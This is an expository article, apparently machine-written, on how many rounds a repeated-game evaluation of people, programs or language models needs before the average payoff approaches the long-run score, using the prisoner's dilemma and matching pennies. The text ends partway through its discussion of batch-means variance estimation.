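# How many rounds a repeated-game evaluation needs to estimate an agent's long-run score

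## What is a long-run score, and what does a short run measure?

In a repeated-game evaluation, an agent plays one simple game many times against the same opponent and receives a payoff after every round. The agent may be a person, a computer program with a written strategy, or a language model that reads the rules as text and answers with a move. Economists and psychologists use such games to study cooperation and competition among people, and AI researchers now give them to language models.

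A run of ten rounds yields ten payoffs and their average, but the tester often wants the average that the agent would earn if play never stopped. This is the agent's long-run score, and nobody can observe it directly, because every run ends. Current tests of language models are short. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) and *Skill Issue* (2026) both use runs of 10 rounds, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses 15. Whether the average over so few rounds is close to the long-run score depends on the game and on how the players behave.

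### Two games

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so a player with a visible pattern will lose to an opponent who spots it. A player who picks each side with equal chance can expect to average zero against any opponent. An agent's score can also depend on its seat. If an agent that always shows tails plays a copy of itself, the copy in seat 1 earns +1 every round and the copy in seat 2 earns −1, so a tester has to try an agent in both seats.

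An average can hide how an agent plays this game. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave language models single decisions in a version with unequal prizes, each in a fresh conversation. In the variant whose prizes are in the same proportions as the ordinary game, the model Gemma 4, as player 1, picked each of its two actions half the time. It chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. From here on, a stable agent is one that follows an unchanging rule with no element of chance, and a random agent is one that chooses by chance with probabilities that follow an unchanging rule. Gemma 4 behaved there as a stable agent, but its overall frequencies resembled those of a random agent.

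The prisoner's dilemma leaves room for cooperation. Each player either cooperates or defects.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out. Repetition matters because a player can respond to the opponent's move in later rounds. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. All later examples use these payoffs, as do the three language-model tests named above.

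### The average, the long-run score and the discounted score

Write r(1) for an agent's payoff in round 1, r(2) for its payoff in round 2, and so on. The average over the first T rounds is

A(T) = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)] / T.

The long-run score is the value that this average approaches as T grows without limit:

L = lim A(T) as T → ∞.

An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round, when tit-for-tat cooperates, and 1 in every later round. Its average after T rounds is 1 + 4/T, which approaches its long-run score of 1 as T grows. A ten-round test gives 1.4, which overstates the long-run score by 40 percent, and a hundred-round test gives 1.04.

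A discounted score weights early rounds more heavily. Each round counts a fixed fraction δ (a number between 0 and 1) of the round before it:

D(δ) = (1 − δ) × [r(1) + δ r(2) + δ² r(3) + …].

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights add up to 1, which puts the score on the same scale as a single payoff. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) gives the other usual interpretation of δ, as the probability after each round that another follows. Round k then takes place with probability δ to the power k − 1, and a run lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. (Stopping at random also affects how players behave.) For the constant defector against tit-for-tat, the discounted score is 1 + 4(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 this is 1.4, the same as the plain average over ten rounds, which is the expected length of a run at that δ.

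*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a discount by its effective horizon, the number of rounds after which no more than half of the total weight remains. At δ = 0.95 the horizon is 14 rounds. After 100 rounds the remaining weight is about 0.006, and payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma lie between 0 and 5, so later rounds can change any agent's discounted score by no more than 0.03. The long-run score, however, gives no weight to the first 100 rounds, or even the first million, so those rounds are evidence about it only if the agent's later play resembles its earlier play.

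Theorists often approximate the long-run score by the discounted score with δ close to 1. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013) explain when this works in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*. If payoffs are bounded and the average payoff converges, then as δ approaches 1, the discounted score converges to the same limit. By a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, the converse also holds for bounded payoffs. At a fixed δ, the two scores can still differ. For example, an agent that earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has a long-run score of 0.5, but its discounted score at δ = 0.9 is 0.526 if the sequence starts with 1 and 0.474 if it starts with 0.

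### An average that never settles

A long-run score does not always exist. Suppose an agent's payoffs follow a sequence that Hutter uses as an example: 1 for one round, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. An agent can produce this sequence in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always defects. Defecting then earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so the agent only has to count rounds and switch its move at the end of each block.

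| Block | Payoff in each round of the block | Rounds played by the end of the block | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0 | 63 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 1 | 511 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,023 | 0.333 |

Each new block is slightly longer than all the earlier ones combined, so it can always pull the average back. However many rounds are played, the average keeps returning to exactly one third at the end of each block of zeros and rising to about two thirds at the end of each block of ones. A tester who stops after 511 rounds reports about twice the score of one who stops after 1,023, and a tester who looks only at rounds 300 to 500 sees 201 payoffs of 1 in a row and may well conclude that the agent has settled. Bishop and colleagues construct a worse case, with block lengths of 1, 2, 6,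 24, 120 and so on. The later blocks are each far longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the average swings over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

Game theorists usually deal with the problem by convention. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, define a player's payoff as the lower limit of the average, the bottom of the band in which it keeps swinging. Under this definition, the doubling-block agent scores one third. The convention gives every agent a score, but it doesn't help a tester who has to guess that lower limit from a finite run.

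Bishop and colleagues cite a result that the long-run average exists when a process has finitely many possible states and the agent's move depends only on the current state. Two players with limited memories and unchanging rules form such a process. The result doesn't cover the doubling-block agent, because its count of rounds grows without limit. No real machine could keep such a count forever, but a counter of 20 binary digits is enough to sustain the swings in the average for a million rounds. The result shows that the average eventually settles, but not how long that takes.

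### Why a payoff in every round helps

Both games give payoffs after each round, but many games do not. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, compare them with a pursuit game in which three predators chase one prey around a grid of sixteen cells for six rounds. Every player receives 0 in each of the first five rounds. In the sixth, the winning side receives 6 and the losing side −6, for an average of 1 or −1 per round. A tester who stops after five rounds records an average of 0 for both sides and learns nothing from the payoffs.

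Six hundred rounds of the pursuit game therefore produce 100 informative payoffs, while six hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma produce 600. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the prisoner's dilemma, since payoffs within one run are seldom independent. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 in every round, so the six-hundredth payoff adds little information to the first. But an early payoff in these games already reflects how the two players respond to each other. In the video game Pac-Man, many of the opening moves earn the same score whoever makes them, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo judge that a test needs at least dozens of steps before the averages become at all stable.

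### Reliability and efficiency

The same paper defines what a tester gains and loses by playing more rounds. It treats a test of social intelligence as a sample of games, opponents, seats and run lengths. If the game and the opponent are fixed, the tester chooses only the number of rounds in a run and the number of runs.

Reliability concerns how close the test result comes to the true value. Imagine that the tester repeats the whole test many times. The test error TE is the mean of the squared difference between result and true value, and it splits into two parts:

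TE = (average result − true value)² + variance of the results.

The first term, the squared bias, is the part of the error that stays the same each time the tester repeats the test, and the variance is the part that changes. Reliability is then any quantity that falls as TE rises, and the paper suggests e^(−TE), which equals 1 for a perfect test. The paper attributes bias to badly sampled exercises or the wrong number of steps, and high variance to too few exercises. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, add that high variance can also come from exercises that are too short.

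Efficiency is reliability divided by the time the test takes, which the tester can count in rounds. Reliability and speed conflict because an endless test would be perfectly reliable, and every round the tester cuts to save time removes evidence.

A constant defector playing against tit-for-tat illustrates the definitions. The paper scales all payoffs to between −1 and 1, which multiplies every difference between payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.4. Neither player randomizes, so the variance is zero and all of the error is bias.

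| Rounds | Average payoff | Gap to the long-run score of 1 | Reliability | Efficiency per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.9997 | 0.01 |

Reliability rises with every added round, but efficiency peaks at two rounds, where the measured average is three times the long-run score. Maximizing efficiency is therefore a poor way to choose a run length. Efficiency is better suited to comparing games, which is how the paper uses it. A tester does better to set the largest acceptable error and then find the smallest number of rounds that stays within it.

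Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rate each game yes or no on reliability and efficiency, without figures, because the true value is unknown for most games. The prisoner's dilemma passes on both, while matching pennies passes only on efficiency. Its failure on reliability seems inconsistent with their own discussion of the game, where they write that some pairs of agents are stable from the second step and that a test of "only a few dozen steps" usually gives a good approximation. They fail the game because every agent earns the same against a random opponent, however intelligent the agent is. That is a fair objection to matching pennies as a test of intelligence, but it doesn't affect the number of rounds needed, because an agent's average against a random opponent does approach its true value, which is zero for every agent.

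"A few dozen" is also a judgment, and it suits some pairs of players better than others. After 36 rounds, the constant defector's average against tit-for-tat is 1.11, close to its long-run score of 1. In matching pennies against a random opponent, the typical error after 36 rounds is still a sixth of a point on a scale only two points wide. According to the paper, the approximation is slower when a random agent takes part, "but not much slower".

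The paper makes one further exception, for agents that might change their behaviour at step 10,000. Everything the tester had measured up to then would differ completely from their long-run score. Suppose two players cooperate for 9,999 rounds, one of them playing tit-for-tat, and the other defects from round 10,000 onwards. The defector averages 3 just before the switch, then earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Its long-run score is therefore 1, but its average doesn't come within 0.1 of that until after round 200,000. The paper notes that the problem arises only without discounting. At δ = 0.999, the switch lowers the discounted score by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

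### Start-up bias, sampling error and late change

These examples contain three different reasons why the average over a finite run can miss the long-run score.

Start-up bias arises because early rounds differ from later ones. The constant defector's single payoff of 5 causes a small bias, and an agent that needs time to learn the game or its opponent would have a larger one. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose splitting a test into a learning phase and an evaluation phase and ignoring the payoffs from the learning phase.

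Sampling error comes from chance, either in the agents' moves or in the game itself. A fair random player in matching pennies has a long-run score of zero, but its average cannot be zero after an odd number of rounds, and two runs of the same length will usually give different results. Sampling error is the variance term in the formula for test error.

Late change is a change in how an agent plays after its play had seemed settled, like the switch at round 10,000. It enters the formula as bias, as start-up effects do, but the tester can't discard or correct the affected payoffs because they come after the run ends. The tester can't rule out late change from a finite record without assuming something about the agent.

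Repeating the test reduces only one of the three problems, sampling error. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tests each language model against tit-for-tat and other fixed opponents in 30 separate runs of 10 rounds per condition. Averaging over 30 runs shrinks the sampling error considerably, which suits a study that compares conditions. If the same design were used to estimate a long-run score, it would keep all of its start-up bias, because each run starts again from round 1. A constant defector would average 1.4 against tit-for-tat in every run, and so 1.4 overall. The design would also miss an agent that changed its play in round 11, since all 300 payoffs come from the first 10 rounds of a run.

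## How quickly does the average settle for agents that follow a fixed rule?

Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) point out in *Repeated games for multiagent systems* that two stable agents follow the same path in any two independent runs. A tester therefore learns nothing new by repeating a run, and the only remaining error depends on the run's length. If both players also have limited memory, this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds.

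### A strategy as a machine

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) models a player as a machine with a finite number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Each state determines the machine's move. The next state depends only on the current state and the opponent's move, so the machine's current state is its only memory of earlier rounds.

An agent that always defects needs one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the opponent's latest move determines which comes next. A strategy that answers a defection with three rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation needs four, because it has to track how many rounds of punishment are left.

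A machine with few states can still depend on moves made arbitrarily many rounds ago. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) gives an example with only two states. In one state the machine cooperates whatever the opponent last did, and in the other it copies the opponent's last move. Every cooperation by the opponent switches the state. To predict how this machine will answer a defection, an observer may have to know whether the opponent has cooperated an odd or an even number of times since the start, and no fixed number of recent rounds is enough to tell. Some other simple rules can't be carried out by any machine with a finite number of states. An agent that cooperates whenever its opponent has cooperated at least half the time has to keep a count that can grow without limit, as does the doubling-block agent,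 whose average never settled.

### Why play has to repeat

Suppose player 1's machine has p states and player 2's has q. In every round the two machines are in one of p × q possible pairs of states. That pair determines both players' moves and payoffs, as well as the next pair.

Within p × q + 1 rounds, some pair must occur twice. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) explains the same step for a single machine by noting that if N + 1 items go into N boxes, some box must hold at least two. Once a pair repeats, everything that followed its first occurrence follows again, including the next return of the same pair.

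Every run therefore starts with a lead-in of m rounds (possibly zero) and then repeats a cycle of c rounds forever. No pair occurs twice within the lead-in and the first pass through the cycle, so m + c is at most p × q. For any number of players, the cycle is at most as long as the product of the sizes of all their machines (Neyman, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*). The long-run score always exists in such games, as Chen (2010) also notes in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, and it equals the average payoff over one cycle.

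The payoffs of the lead-in don't count toward the long-run score, but the opening moves can decide which cycle the players end up in. Dilão and Graciano observe in *Evaluating deterministic policies in two-player iterated games* that the average payoffs of two deterministic players depend on both players' first moves as well as on their rules. For example, two players who copy each other's last move each earn 3 per round forever if both open with cooperation. If only one opens with defection, they take turns defecting and each averages 2.5. If both open with defection, each earns 1 per round. Leaving the first round out of the average therefore doesn't remove its effect on later payoffs.

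### The error bound

Let R be the game's highest payoff minus its lowest. R is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in matching pennies. The long-run score L lies between the highest and lowest payoffs, so no single payoff can differ from L by more than R.

Now add up the differences between each payoff and L over T rounds. The lead-in contributes at most mR. Each complete cycle contributes zero, because its payoffs average exactly L. The run may stop partway through a cycle, and those last rounds, fewer than c of them, contribute less than cR. Dividing by T gives

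|A(T) − L| ≤ (m + c)R / T.

Running ten times as many rounds makes this bound ten times smaller. For a random agent, the typical error falls only in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rounds. When the constant defector plays tit-for-tat, the lead-in and the cycle each last one round, so the bound is 10/T, and the actual error is 4/T.

The bound overstates the effect of the unfinished cycle. The differences from L cancel over a full cycle, so the rounds already played can be far above L only if the missing rounds are far below it. This limits the unfinished cycle's contribution to cR/4, which tightens the bound to (m + c/4)R/T.

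*Model Selection for Average Reward RL* (Masoumian and Wright, 2024) uses a similar formula from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. A fixed policy's expected total payoff over T rounds is T times its long-run average, plus a constant that depends on the starting state, plus a remainder that vanishes as T grows. When play cycles, the remainder can keep oscillating, but it stays bounded, so the gap between the expected average over T rounds and the long-run average still shrinks like 1/T.

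### Tit-for-tat against an alternator

Suppose tit-for-tat meets an agent that alternates between defection and cooperation, defecting first. Tit-for-tat is always one move behind.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Alternator | Tit-for-tat's payoff | Tit-for-tat's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 2.50 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 1.67 |
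| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 2.50 |
| 11 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 2.27 |
| 100 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 2.50 |
| 101 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 2.48 |

Each machine has two states, so four pairs are possible, but only two occur. Play alternates between them from the first round, so the cycle lasts two rounds, and tit-for-tat's long-run score is 2.5. After an odd number of rounds T, it has earned 5 in (T − 1)/2 of them and 0 in the rest, so its average is 2.5 − 2.5/T. The shortfall is 0.23 at 11 rounds and 0.025 at 101. The simple bound on the shortfall is 10/T, and the tighter bound is 2.5/T, which matches it exactly.

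The error is zero after any even number of rounds, so two rounds are as accurate as two million. Extending the run from 10 rounds to 11 makes the estimate worse. Similarly, for any pair of finite machines, the average over a whole number of cycles equals the long-run score once the tester has dropped the rounds before the cycle begins. Dropping more rounds than necessary does no harm, since a cycle can be measured from any point in it.

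The tester usually sees an agent's moves but not its internal state, and different rules can produce the same moves. Against this alternator, the agent that cooperates when its opponent has cooperated at least half the time makes the same move as tit-for-tat in every round, provided it opens with cooperation. Fifty repetitions of a two-round pattern are good evidence of a two-round cycle, but a machine that counts rounds could still change its play later.

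### Why one or two rounds cannot show the value of cooperation

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates has a long-run score of 3 and an agent that always defects has a long-run score of 1, but a very short test doesn't show this difference.

| Rounds | Total for the constant cooperator | Total for the constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 |

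Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects is ahead of one that always cooperates after one round, because tit-for-tat has not yet responded. They are level after two rounds, and the cooperator leads from the third. By round 10 the cooperator's average is 1.6 higher, compared with a long-run difference of 2. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) states that a learning algorithm has to judge cooperation over at least two rounds. Two are enough in that paper's version of the game, where defecting against a cooperator scores 4 instead of 5.

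Less forgiving opponents delay the result further. Poland and Hutter also use an opponent that defects at first and cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row. With the payoffs used here, a constant cooperator earns nothing for three rounds and 3 per round after that, while a constant defector earns 1 per round throughout. The cooperator gets ahead in round 5, with 6 points to 5. If the opponent requires k cooperative moves in a row, the cooperator needs more than 1.5k rounds to get ahead, which is 151 rounds for k = 100. This delay can mislead agents as well as testers. One of the paper's two learning algorithms planned up to eight rounds ahead and learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but it never learned to cooperate with the opponent that required three cooperative moves.

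A single lapse, by contrast, changes the average in a short run but not the long-run score. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates forever earns 5, 0, 3, 3 and so on, so its average after T rounds is 3 − 1/T from the second round onwards. Burkov and Chaib-draa say this behaviour earns less on average than steady cooperation. That is true of every finite run of two or more rounds, but the long-run scores are equal.

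### How the required rounds grow with memory

An agent that remembers only its own last three moves can go through all eight possible memories before it repeats itself. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) gives the sequence 10111000 as an example. If 1 stands for defection, 0 stands for cooperation and the opponent always defects, these digits are also the agent's payoffs. The agent's long-run score is 0.5, but its average is 0.8 after 5 rounds and still 0.518 after 85.

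Sequences of this kind exist for any memory length, and each extra remembered move doubles the cycle's length. With ten remembered moves, the cycle can last 1,024 rounds. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies follows such a cycle, with 512 heads and 512 tails. Player 2 shows heads for the first 1,024 rounds while recording player 1's moves, then uses the recording to show the opposite of player 1's move in every later round.

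Player 1 wins half of the first 1,024 rounds and loses every later one. Its average score is 0 after 1,024 rounds, −0.9 after 10,240 and −0.99 after 102,400, and it approaches a long-run score of −1, the worst possible. Neyman notes more generally that a large enough machine for player 2 will eventually win every round against player 1's machine, however many states player 1's machine has.

Player 2's recording takes only 128 bytes, but a 128-byte memory can be in more than 10^308 different states, so a bound based on counting pairs of states is useless for almost any real program. Using the actual lengths of the lead-in and cycle, 1,024 rounds each, gives a bound of 0.4 at round 10,240, where the true error is 0.1. Masoumian and Wright prove that, in the worst case, the total payoff a learner must give up while working out an opponent's fixed strategy grows exponentially with the number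 of past rounds the opponent uses.

The count is more helpful when both players base their moves only on the last n rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^n possible recent histories, and m + c is at most 4^n.

| Rounds both players remember | Possible recent histories | Rounds that guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 2 | 16 | 800 |
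| 3 | 64 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 52 million |

These are worst cases. Tit-for-tat and the alternator belong in the first row, and their averages stay within 0.1 of their long-run scores from round 24 on.

The number of rounds needed also depends on the opponent. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) presents trained machines with 16 states, two of which went unused after training. These machines choose a move based on both their state and the opponent's last move, so each corresponds to a machine of Rubinstein's type with up to 32 states. Two different machines have up to 1,024 pairs of states, as in the fourth row of the table. But a machine playing a copy of itself is always in the same state as the copy, so there are at most 32 pairs. The two also always make the same move, which reduces R to 2.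 About 640 rounds are then enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, compared with about 51,000 for two different machines.

Ranking agents can take far longer than scoring them. In *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies*, Kretz (2011) had every deterministic strategy with a given short memory play every other, and recorded when the winners stopped changing. For strategies that remember one move by each player, and with the payoffs used here, the winners stopped changing at round 8 if strategies also played themselves and at round 363 if they did not. Yet every pairing had completed its first cycle by round 4.

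When strategies remembered the opponent's last three moves, there were about 537 million pairings. All of them had completed a cycle by round 64, but under some payoffs the winners were still changing at round 30,000. Kretz could not rule out arithmetic errors in calculations of this size, but we should expect ranks to change slowly when scores are close. If one agent gains a 5-point lead in the lead-in and another earns 0.001 more per round afterwards, the second needs 5,000 rounds to catch up. Kretz's tournament also eliminated below-average strategies in stages, so a small change in scores could change which strategies reached the next stage.

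### Do language models fit the picture?

The cycle argument holds only if there are finitely many states and no randomness. A language model that receives the full record of play before each move gets a longer input every round, so its input never repeats exactly, even if the moves do. Models have a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but it is far too large for the bound to be useful.

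A tester can restore the bound by showing the model only the last few rounds, without a round number. If the model sees three rounds, its opponent looks back no further, and the model always gives the same reply to the same text, 3,200 rounds would guarantee an error of at most 0.1. However, the tester is then measuring an agent with a short memory, which may play differently from the same model with the full record.

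Identical replies are hard to guarantee, even from the same model and prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and testers often try to remove chance by making it always choose the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that greedy decoding would give the same reply to the same prompt every time if the arithmetic were exact. But computers round their numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

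*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B replied to a prompt differently in a batch of 8 identical prompts than when the prompt was run alone, starting at the 58th token. Three larger batches gave the same reply as the prompt run alone. This test used only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

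*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives a rate for data-processing tasks, with 50 outputs per test item. Between about 1 and 7 percent of outputs differed in wording, but more than 99 percent were equivalent in meaning. The rate of agreement for moves in a game is probably closer to the second figure, since many differently worded replies lead to the same move. However, none of these three studies measured moves in a repeated game, and small differences can grow more when a model reasons at length before each move.

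The effect of a rare slip depends on how the players respond to it. If a model cooperates every round against tit-for-tat but defects once by accident, it loses one point in total and its long-run score stays at 3. If the model also plays tit-for-tat, the same accident starts the alternating pattern described above, and both players average 2.5 from then on unless another slip occurs. At an assumed rate of one slip per thousand moves, the model has a 1 percent chance of slipping in a 10-round run and a 63 percent chance in a 1,000-round run. Such a model is technically a random agent, although it would behave like a stable one in most short runs.

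## How many more rounds does a random agent need?

A random agent can earn a different average each time it plays, so no number of rounds guarantees an average close to its long-run score. For example, a fair random player in matching pennies wins all of its first ten rounds about once in a thousand runs. The tester therefore has to choose a margin of error and a level of confidence. At 95 percent confidence, about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test would give an average within the margin.

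### Independent rounds

The simplest case is an agent whose payoffs have the same probabilities in every round and are independent, meaning that payoffs in some rounds don't help predict payoffs in others. An agent that plays matching pennies by flipping a fair coin each round meets both conditions, because it wins each round with probability one half whatever its opponent does.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single payoff, which is the square root of its average squared distance from the long-run score. The variance of one payoff is σ². Variances of independent payoffs add up, so the total over T rounds has variance Tσ². Dividing the total by T to get the average divides the variance by T², which leaves σ²/T. The standard error is the square root of that:

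standard error = σ / √T.

Four times as many rounds halve the standard error. The average of many independent payoffs also follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, and a normal quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its centre 95 percent of the time. For a margin of h, the tester therefore needs

T = (1.96 σ / h)².

In matching pennies with a fair random player, σ is 1. A margin of 0.1 takes about 384 rounds, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 38,400. A ten-round run has a margin of about 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.

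The prisoner's dilemma has a wider range of payoffs. If both players cooperate with probability one half, the four outcomes are equally likely, the long-run score is 2.25 and σ is 1.92, so a margin of 0.1 requires about 1,420 rounds. An agent's σ cannot exceed half the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. That limit is 2.5 in this game, so about 2,400 rounds are enough for any agent with independent payoffs.

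### Hoeffding's guarantee

The normal distribution is an approximation, and it can be poor in short runs. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it. In the form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, it limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For T independent payoffs in a game whose payoffs span a range R, it implies that

chance of an error of h or more ≤ 2 exp(−2Th² / R²).

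Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives T = 1.84 (R/h)². In matching pennies, R is 2, so a margin of 0.1 takes about 738 rounds and a margin of 0.01 takes about 73,800. These counts are nearly twice those from the normal approximation, but the guarantee holds at every run length and the tester doesn't need to know σ.

The guarantee requires more rounds than necessary when payoffs vary little. Suppose player 1 shows heads 90 percent of the time against an opponent that always shows heads. Its long-run score is 0.8 and its σ is 0.6, so 138 rounds give a margin of 0.1, but Hoeffding's inequality still requires 738. A tester who doesn't know σ can estimate it from the payoffs, but the estimate is unreliable in a short run. In a run of ten rounds, this player wins every round 35 percent of the time. The payoffs are then all the same, so the estimated standard error is zero.

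### Random and stable agents compared

For two stable agents with two internal states each, the earlier bound of (m + c)R/T is at most 8/T in matching pennies. The table also includes the pair in which player 2 records its opponent's moves for 1,024 rounds before exploiting them. The error for that pair is 1,024/T.

| Largest acceptable error | Two stable agents with two states each | Stable pair with the 1,024-round recording | Fair random player, 95% confidence | Fair random player, Hoeffding |
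|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 10,240 | 384 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 102,400 | 38,400 | 73,800 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 1,024,000 | 3.84 million | 7.38 million |

Each extra decimal place of precision requires ten times as many rounds for a stable pair and a hundred times as many for a random agent. A random agent therefore needs more rounds if the tester wants enough precision, but at the margins most testers would accept, a stable agent with a long memory can need more than a random one. The round counts for stable pairs guarantee an error within the margin, while those for a random agent allow the error to exceed it in 5 percent of tests.

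### When rounds depend on earlier rounds

Payoffs from different rounds of a repeated game are seldom independent, because the players respond to each other. If each player is a machine with a finite number of states and chooses randomly, the current pair of states determines only the probability of each possible next pair. The sequence of pairs is then a Markov chain, meaning that once the current pair is known, earlier pairs don't help predict the next one.

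Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma either both cooperate, earning 3 each, or both defect, earning 1 each. After every round, both switch with a 5 percent chance, which they could coordinate by watching the same random signal. Over the long run they spend half their rounds in each state, so their long-run score is 2, and σ is 1, as it is in matching pennies. But the payoff stays the same for 20 rounds on average before it changes, so each payoff is a good predictor of the next.

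Autocorrelation, the correlation between payoffs a given number of rounds apart, measures this dependence. Here, neighbouring payoffs are equal with probability 0.95 and different with probability 0.05, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Each further round of separation multiplies the correlation by 0.9, so payoffs ten rounds apart still have a correlation of 0.35.

Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, give the formula that replaces σ² when rounds depend on one another. Their subject is a technique in which statisticians simulate a Markov chain and average its output to estimate a quantity that they can't calculate directly, which is the same problem as estimating a long-run score from a run. Over a long run, the variance of the average is approximately v/T, where v is the variance of one payoff plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later payoffs. For the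 switching pair,

v = 1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19.

The variance of the average is 19 times what it would be with independent rounds, so the tester needs 19 times as many rounds. A margin of 0.1 takes about 7,300 rounds, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 730,000.

Another way to express this is the effective number of rounds, which is the number of independent rounds that would give the same precision. *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator* (2019) defines it, under the name effective sample size, as Tσ²/v. For the switching pair this is T/19, so 7,300 rounds give the same precision as 384 independent ones. The formula gives too low a number for very short runs, but even the exact number for ten rounds is only about 1.4. In 63 percent of ten-round runs the pair never switches, and the average is exactly 3 or 1, one point from the long-run score.

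A tester who overlooks the dependence between rounds will be overconfident. If the tester stops after 384 rounds and reports a margin of 0.1, the long-run score will be within that margin of the estimate only about 35 percent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't fix this, because it also requires independent rounds.

Dependence between rounds can also reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose a player cooperates with probability one half against tit-for-tat. Defecting raises the player's payoff in the current round but lowers it in the next, when tit-for-tat retaliates, so low payoffs tend to follow high ones. Payoffs in consecutive rounds have a correlation of −0.36, and payoffs further apart are uncorrelated. This reduces v from 3.69 to 1.06. A margin of 0.1 therefore takes about 410 rounds, compared with 1,420 against an opponent that also cooperates at random half the time, although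 the long-run score is 2.25 in both cases.

### Estimating the variance from a single run

The tester rarely knows an agent's switching probability and so can't calculate v in advance. Flegal and colleagues recommend estimating it with batch means. The tester divides a run of T rounds into a batches of b rounds each and takes the average payoff in each batch. If the batches are long enough, their averages are nearly independent, and the scatter among them shows how much an average over b rounds varies by chance. The estimate is

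v ≈ b / (a − 1) × [sum over batches of (batch average − overall average)²],

and the standard error of the overall average is the square root of v/T.

The method fails when batches are too short. If a batch is shorter than a typical stretch of equal payoffs, neighbouring batches often fall within the same stretch, but the formula treats them as independent. The table gives the average result for the switching pair over a run of 7,300 rounds, where the true v is 19 and the true margin is 0.1.

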